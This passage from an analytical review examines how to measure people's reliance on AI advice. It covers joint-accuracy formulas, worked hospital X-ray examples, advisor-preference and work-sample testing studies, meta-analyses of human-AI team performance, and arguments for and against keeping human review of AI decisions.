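If the chatbot's memo contains 20 claims and the manager keeps 18, the adoption rate is 90 percent. That is good if the two discarded claims were the false ones, and bad if they were true. Expert reviewers working blind could judge whether the staffing figure is right, but they couldn't settle whether shorter waits matter more than better care on the wards. The review would also need a separate question about what the memo leaves out, because the manager can't accept or reject a maintenance cost that the memo never mentions.

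Edit distance is the number of words added, removed or replaced, often divided by the length of the text. Adding "not" to the recommendation in a 500-word memo changes 0.2 percent of the words but reverses the advice. A manager could also rewrite every sentence of an AI's plan and still adopt all of it. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest comparing the meaning of sentences and paragraphs, which would help detect ideas kept in new wording.

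Researchers could measure influence across turns by asking the manager after each reply how strongly they favour nurses. Suppose the manager suggests nurses, the chatbot agrees, and the manager's support rises from 60 to 80 percent. Researchers using this measure would attribute the 20-point rise to the chatbot, although the idea was the manager's. They could learn more by randomly varying the chatbot's opening suggestion and comparing people's final preferences.

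Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who rely heavily on an AI and do little checking may be over-relying on it, even when the usual measures look fine. This is a reasonable warning sign, but a manager who already knows the staffing figures has little reason to open a link to them.

When judging reliance by later outcomes, Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as relying on the AI and failing to achieve the goal. They define under-reliance as not relying on it and failing, when relying on it would have worked. Only the definition of under-reliance depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 100 hospitals follow an AI's plan and 60 miss their targets, while 80 of 100 similar hospitals miss theirs without the AI. All 60 would count as cases of over-reliance, although the plan helped about 20 hospitals succeed. Asking people whether they are satisfied wouldn't solve this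 problem, because the AI may have changed what they wanted.

### Advisors that share a person's decision or reasons

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested whether people prefer advisors that agree with them. The researchers gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used it to infer which option best fit each person's values in eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. For each dilemma, participants read replies from three AI advisors and chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

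| Advisor | Recommended the favoured option | Argued from the person's values | Share of choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both aligned | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Decision aligned | Yes | No | 29% |
| Reasons aligned | No | Yes | 40% |

The most popular advisor used the person's own values to argue for the option those values seemed to oppose. The researchers suggest that people may want alternatives based on what they care about. If so, counting how often people and advisors agree would undervalue the advisor people most wanted to consult.

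A simpler explanation is that people ignored the reasons and chose an advisor only by which option it recommended. Two advisors recommended the favoured option, so they split the choices of everyone who preferred it, while only one recommended the less favoured option. If people preferred the less favoured option 40 percent of the time, the advisors would receive 30, 30 and 40 percent of choices, almost exactly what happened. This is plausible because the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, and they acknowledge that people might not have chosen it themselves. People chose the two advisors who recommended the same option for different reasons about equally often (31 and 29 percent), so there is little evidence that reasons mattered.

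Participants then considered using the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would say. The reasons-aligned advisor lost its lead, and participants did not clearly prefer any advisor. They could also refuse to use any advisor, and did so 12 percent of the time when the advisor would only give advice, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act for them. The 26-point difference between advising and acting is the most convincing result because the tasks were the same, whereas the drafting tasks involved different situations.

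All of these choices were hypothetical, and participants couldn't question the advisors. But if people behave similarly at work, an organisation can't predict how often its staff will let an AI act by measuring how often they ask it for advice.

### Testing people while they use AI

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* proposes work-sample tests, in which candidates do a realistic task with a live AI assistant and examiners mark the finished work against written criteria. Two candidates can write quite different memos and both pass. The method works for texts that are partly right, because examiners can mark each criterion separately. It works less well for questions of value, because someone has to decide what the criteria should reward.

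A candidate might simply paste the task into the AI and submit its reply. The researchers call the success rate of the best low-effort strategy of this kind the "AI floor". If the floor is *c*, and a fraction *F* of candidates at some skill level can do the human part of the task, then

share who pass = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*

With a floor of 50 percent and an *F* of 40 percent, 70 percent of these candidates pass. For candidates with a 50 percent chance of being able to do the human part, a test made of such tasks would have to be three times as long to match the precision of one with no floor.

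Test designers can estimate the floor by trying the low-effort strategies themselves. The researchers currently screen each new task with five attempts. If copying fails all five times, they can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below 45 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 10 percent, they need 29 failures in a row.

After candidates submit their work, examiners switch off the AI and ask short questions about the work. An answer counts as right if it accurately describes what the candidate submitted, even if the submission is wrong. These questions could identify someone who submitted a memo without understanding it, which edit distance can't do.

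The evidence comes from about 700 simulated attempts to pass by copying, all with one AI model. In a later grading test, only one of 155 copied answers reached the passing standard, but the designers had revised the tasks until copying failed with the same model. Judging the submitted work alone was enough to defeat simple copying in ten of 16 tasks. Only three of those ten also withstood every stronger strategy, such as pasting the task in pieces. The researchers haven't yet tested real candidates, and they work for an institute that is developing the test commercially.

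Even with real candidates, a high score on the test wouldn't show that someone relies on AI as much as they should. The designers try to keep only tasks on which copying the AI's answer fails, so copying is nearly always a mistake, as it is in a drill made up only of planted errors. At work, the AI may do many tasks well on its own, so the test would also need tasks on which the AI's first answer is good enough to send.

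## Do better reliance measures mean better team performance?

When a hospital persuades its doctors to accept fewer wrong recommendations, they may also start rejecting more correct ones, as in the example of the reliance drills. Whether they make fewer mistakes overall depends largely on how often the AI is right.

### Joint accuracy

If a question has only two possible answers, a person who sees an AI recommendation can end up right either by accepting a correct recommendation or by rejecting an incorrect one. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *H* the share of correct recommendations that people accept and *F* the accepted-incorrect rate. Then

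joint accuracy = *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*)

If an AI is right 95 percent of the time, rejecting one more percent of its correct recommendations lowers the team's accuracy by 0.95 points, while accepting one more percent of its incorrect ones lowers it by 0.05 points. The first effect is 19 times as large as the second. The ratio would be 4 for an AI that is right 80 percent of the time and 99 for one that is right 99 percent of the time.

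Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write the formula in an equivalent form, as correct acceptances plus correct overrides. Each correct override removes one of the AI's errors and each wrong override adds a new one, so a team beats the AI only if more than half of its overrides are right. People who override too often can't beat the AI, however skilled they are. If the AI makes five errors in 100 cases, someone who overrides it ten times can get at most five of those overrides right, and so can at best match the AI.

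The same accuracy can also come from opposite kinds of reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with an AI that is right in 70 of 100 cases. One group accepts only 30 recommendations, all of them correct. Another accepts 90 and overrides ten correct ones. Both groups get 60 cases right, ten fewer than the AI alone, but the accepted-incorrect rate is zero in the first group and 100 percent in the second.

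### A warning that improves reliance and lowers accuracy

Suppose a hospital's doctors read 20,000 X-rays with a tool that is right 95 percent of the time. The hospital then adds a warning that the tool makes mistakes.

| | Before the warning | With the warning | Tool alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Accepted-incorrect rate | 60% | 40% | 100% |
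| Correct recommendations rejected | 570 | 950 | 0 |
| Incorrect recommendations accepted | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total errors | 1,170 | 1,350 | 1,000 |
| Joint accuracy | 94.15% | 93.25% | 95% |

The accepted-incorrect rate falls by a third, but the doctors make 180 more errors. In both periods they do worse than the tool alone. The clinicians in the ear-image experiment also did worse than the AI, with a final accuracy of about 90 percent compared with its 95 percent.

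Using a better measure than the accepted-incorrect rate, such as *d′*, would not have exposed the problem. The doctors also become better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and *d′* rises from 1.63 to 1.90. The problem is that they were already too reluctant to accept advice from such an accurate tool, and the warning makes them more reluctant. If they kept their improved discrimination but used the best threshold for accepting advice, they would accept 99.4 percent of correct recommendations and 73 percent of incorrect ones. Their joint accuracy would be 95.8 percent, better than the tool's, even though they would accept a larger share of incorrect recommendations than before the warning.

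### When some errors are worse than others

The warning may still be worthwhile if accepting an incorrect recommendation does more harm than rejecting a correct one. It prevents 200 wrong acceptances but causes 380 wrong rejections, so it reduces total harm only if a wrong acceptance is more than 1.9 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If a wrong acceptance is three times as bad, the ranking by accuracy reverses, because the total harm is 3,000 units for the tool alone, 2,370 for the doctors before the warning and 2,150 with it.

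In practice, though, harm usually depends on the final decision, regardless of whether the doctor reached it by accepting or rejecting advice. A doctor who accepts a wrong "no fracture" reading misses a fracture, and so does one who rejects a correct "fracture" reading. Suppose half of the wrists are broken, the tool errs equally often on broken and sound ones, and the warning makes doctors equally suspicious of both readings. Missed fractures then rise from 585 to 675, and unnecessary splints rise by the same amount, so the warning can't be justified however the two errors are weighted.

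The result is different if the warning makes doctors suspicious only of "no fracture" readings. The warning then prevents 100 missed fractures but causes 190 unnecessary splints. If missing a fracture is ten times as bad as an unnecessary splint, that is a large improvement. An auditor needs separate acceptance rates for each kind of recommendation to tell these situations apart.

### Attempts to improve reliance

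In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 crowdworkers answered law school test questions and estimated numbers of objects in pictures, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. About half the advice was bad. In the estimation task, one group saw the AI's reasoning without its final number. This group rejected 43 percent of the bad advice, compared with 15 percent in the group given ordinary advice. But it used only 67 percent of the good advice, compared with 91 percent. Any move towards the AI's number counted as using the advice.

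With equal amounts of good and bad advice, these rates mean that hiding the number raised the share of sound choices about advice from 53 to 55 percent. If 80 percent of the advice had been good and people had behaved the same way, the share would have fallen from 76 to 62 percent. The two displays would produce equal shares at about 54 percent good advice. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for an AI that played devil's advocate, which reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

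A plain disclaimer did better on the law school questions. People used 71 percent of the good advice instead of 66 percent, and rejected 56 percent of the bad advice instead of 44 percent. Their accuracy still didn't change significantly, but with about 200 answers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of several points. Each question also had five possible answers, so someone who rejected bad advice could still choose a wrong answer.

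Accuracy can also improve while people reject fewer of the AI's errors. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the independent tiebreakers rejected far fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who received its advice did. Yet the tiebreaker procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall, because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases and the tiebreakers confirmed far more of its correct answers.

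### Low confidence and little to add

An organisation might hope that people will help most where the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this on the questions where GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, was least confident. People who saw the model's top two answers followed its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong.

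The apparently serious over-reliance in the second figure did little measurable harm. On the questions that the model got wrong, people were right 24.6 percent of the time with its suggestions and 19.3 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9 percent of the time. Those who adopted one were right 22.0 percent of the time, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes correct. If the adopters had rejected every wrong suggestion and done as well as the rejecters, accuracy on these questions would have risen by only about 4 points.

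Across all the low-confidence questions, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The model alone scored 37.7 percent. The suggestions clearly helped, but there is no good evidence that people with suggestions were more accurate than the model alone.

The researchers also tried combining the model's answers with those of unaided people on a wider set of 952 questions, using the confidence of each to decide which answer to use. This raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, a gain of about four questions. The participants were lay people, and specialists might have contributed more.

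### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of earlier research. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with non-generative AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

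When people were better than the AI at a task, people using the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. For example, one group of researchers tested an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 55 to 69 percent at detecting fake hotel reviews and from 81 to 90 percent at identifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

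*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall shortfall disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence makes it less likely that this happened because researchers were learning to combine people and AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. From 1,955 results in 420 papers, they estimate that people with AI outperform people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. Excluding outlying experiments reduces this shortfall to 0.20.

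In the newer analysis, experiments that divided the work between people and AI were associated with better results. Those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The overall pattern is more convincing because it appears in two bodies of research that barely overlap.

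Neither meta-analysis measured how people relied on the AI, but accepting wrong recommendations cannot explain why a team would do worse than the AI alone, because the team then gives the same answer as the AI. In yes-or-no decisions, a team does worse than the AI only when people reject too many correct recommendations for the number of wrong ones they catch. They may reject recommendations too often, or they may be poor at telling which ones to reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures the second problem as discrimination loss.

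### What accuracy leaves out

A team that matches the AI's accuracy can still be better or worse to use, depending on how long its decisions take. *In Search of Verifiability* counts faster decisions as a possible form of complementary performance. If reading an X-ray takes five minutes without an AI tool and two with it, a hospital that reads 20,000 X-rays a year saves 1,000 hours. A warning that adds 30 seconds to each reading would use up 167 of those hours. In the estimation task of *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people who had to work out the AI's number themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer.

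Averages also don't show how work is divided among people. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior experts for cases where a junior colleague and the AI disagree. This would save the experts time, but the cases they still handled would likely be harder and more tiring than an ordinary mix.

Joint accuracy reflects the errors that people and AI share, but it can't show how many there are. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the majority answer from unaided people was right on about half of the questions, and the model was wrong on 31 percent. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have been right and the model wrong on 15.5 percent. The actual figure was 8.9 percent, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been only 8.9 percentage points more accurate than the model alone.

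People and machines both get hard questions wrong, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that both may rely on the same literature, data or assumptions. Adding a second AI doesn't necessarily help. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams gave up correct answers for wrong advice only 1.7 percent of the time overall, but more than 10 percent of the time when two AIs gave the same wrong answer.

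Loss of skill may barely affect joint accuracy while the AI is running. Suppose doctors get so little practice that they start accepting 80 percent of the tool's errors instead of 60 percent. If the tool is right 95 percent of the time, joint accuracy falls by only one percentage point. If the doctors' unaided accuracy has meanwhile dropped from 80 to 65 percent, the hospital may not find out until the tool stops working, unless it regularly tests them without AI.

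It is unclear how often this happens. Berger and colleagues cite evidence that people who rely on satellite navigation learn their surroundings more slowly and less accurately. They also cite mixed results from education and work, including benefits when people try to solve a problem before consulting the AI. The estimates in *AutoAnalysis* don't cover learning or the retention of skills.

An average can also hide unequal treatment of different groups. Suppose the tool is wrong for 4 percent of patients in a group that makes up 90 percent of the total, and for 14 percent of the remaining patients. Its overall accuracy is still 95 percent. If doctors accept 60 percent of its errors in both groups, their reliance looks even-handed, but accepted errors affect 2.4 percent of the larger group and 8.4 percent of the smaller one.

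*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not improve people's accuracy and sometimes widened the racial disparity in their decisions. Explanations don't reliably help either. Schoeffer and colleagues report an earlier study in which people overrode more recommendations when the explanations highlighted gendered features, but did not get better at choosing which ones to override.

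Finally, accuracy doesn't determine who is responsible for a decision. Putting a doctor's name on every reading identifies someone to blame, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that a manager who doesn't understand a system and can't change it is the wrong person to hold responsible. The same objection applies to a doctor who has two minutes per X-ray and no way to find out where the tool fails.

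### Keeping human review when it lowers accuracy

Before the warning, having doctors review every reading lowers the hospital's accuracy by 0.85 percentage points, which adds 170 errors a year. The hospital might accept this for several reasons.

People may be owed a human decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) argues that in fields such as criminal justice, AI should support professional judgement because the decisions involve accountability, dignity and ethical questions that an AI may not fully capture. A judge can listen to a defendant, recognise that a rule is unfair in an unusual case and answer publicly for the result. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that full automation may be ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons. In those cases, it is reasonable to aim for people using AI to do better than people working alone.

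Human review can also protect against faults in the tool. Suppose a fault reduces the tool's accuracy to 60 percent, and doctors continue to accept 97 percent of its correct readings and 60 percent of its incorrect ones. Together they would be 74 percent accurate, 14 points better than the tool alone. Review would then raise accuracy over the whole year if the tool were faulty for more than about three weeks of it. A fault that long is plausible, since the one in Allegheny County's child maltreatment scores lasted for over a year.

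Critics reply that human review often fails to provide the protection that justifies it. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the common claim that putting a human "in the loop" automatically ensures oversight and better performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that people who must approve every decision end up rubber-stamping when there are too many to handle. *In Search of Verifiability* asks whether an AI that far outperforms people should work alone, and calls it arguably naive to treat blind trust as meaningful oversight.

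*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns policing, takes the objection further. It argues that properly checking an AI's analysis can mean redoing it, so an organisation gets the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight. This argument is most persuasive for long analyses. It is weaker for tasks like solving a maze, where checking a proposed path is much quicker than finding one.

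The insurance argument also supports monitoring the tool more strongly than it supports reviewing every case. Specialists could independently read a random 100 X-rays a week, which would take about eight hours at five minutes each. They would normally find about five errors by the tool. If its accuracy fell to 60 percent, they would find about 40, and the hospital would know within a week. Such a small sample could still miss a fault that affected only a few patients, which an attentive doctor reviewing every case might notice.

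The argument for review based on dignity and accountability doesn't depend on catching errors, but it requires a reviewer with the time, information and authority to reach a different decision. A doctor who signs whatever the tool proposes doesn't give the patient that kind of review. The 170 patients who receive wrong readings because of the review also have interests, so a hospital that keeps the review for reasons other than accuracy should say how many extra errors it will accept.

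*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that humans approve individual decisions when the stakes are high or the people affected are vulnerable. For other decisions, it recommends monitoring and periodically reviewing the overall results. This would reserve doctors' time for the cases where a human decision matters most, but periodic reviews may reveal harm to individual patients only after it has happened.
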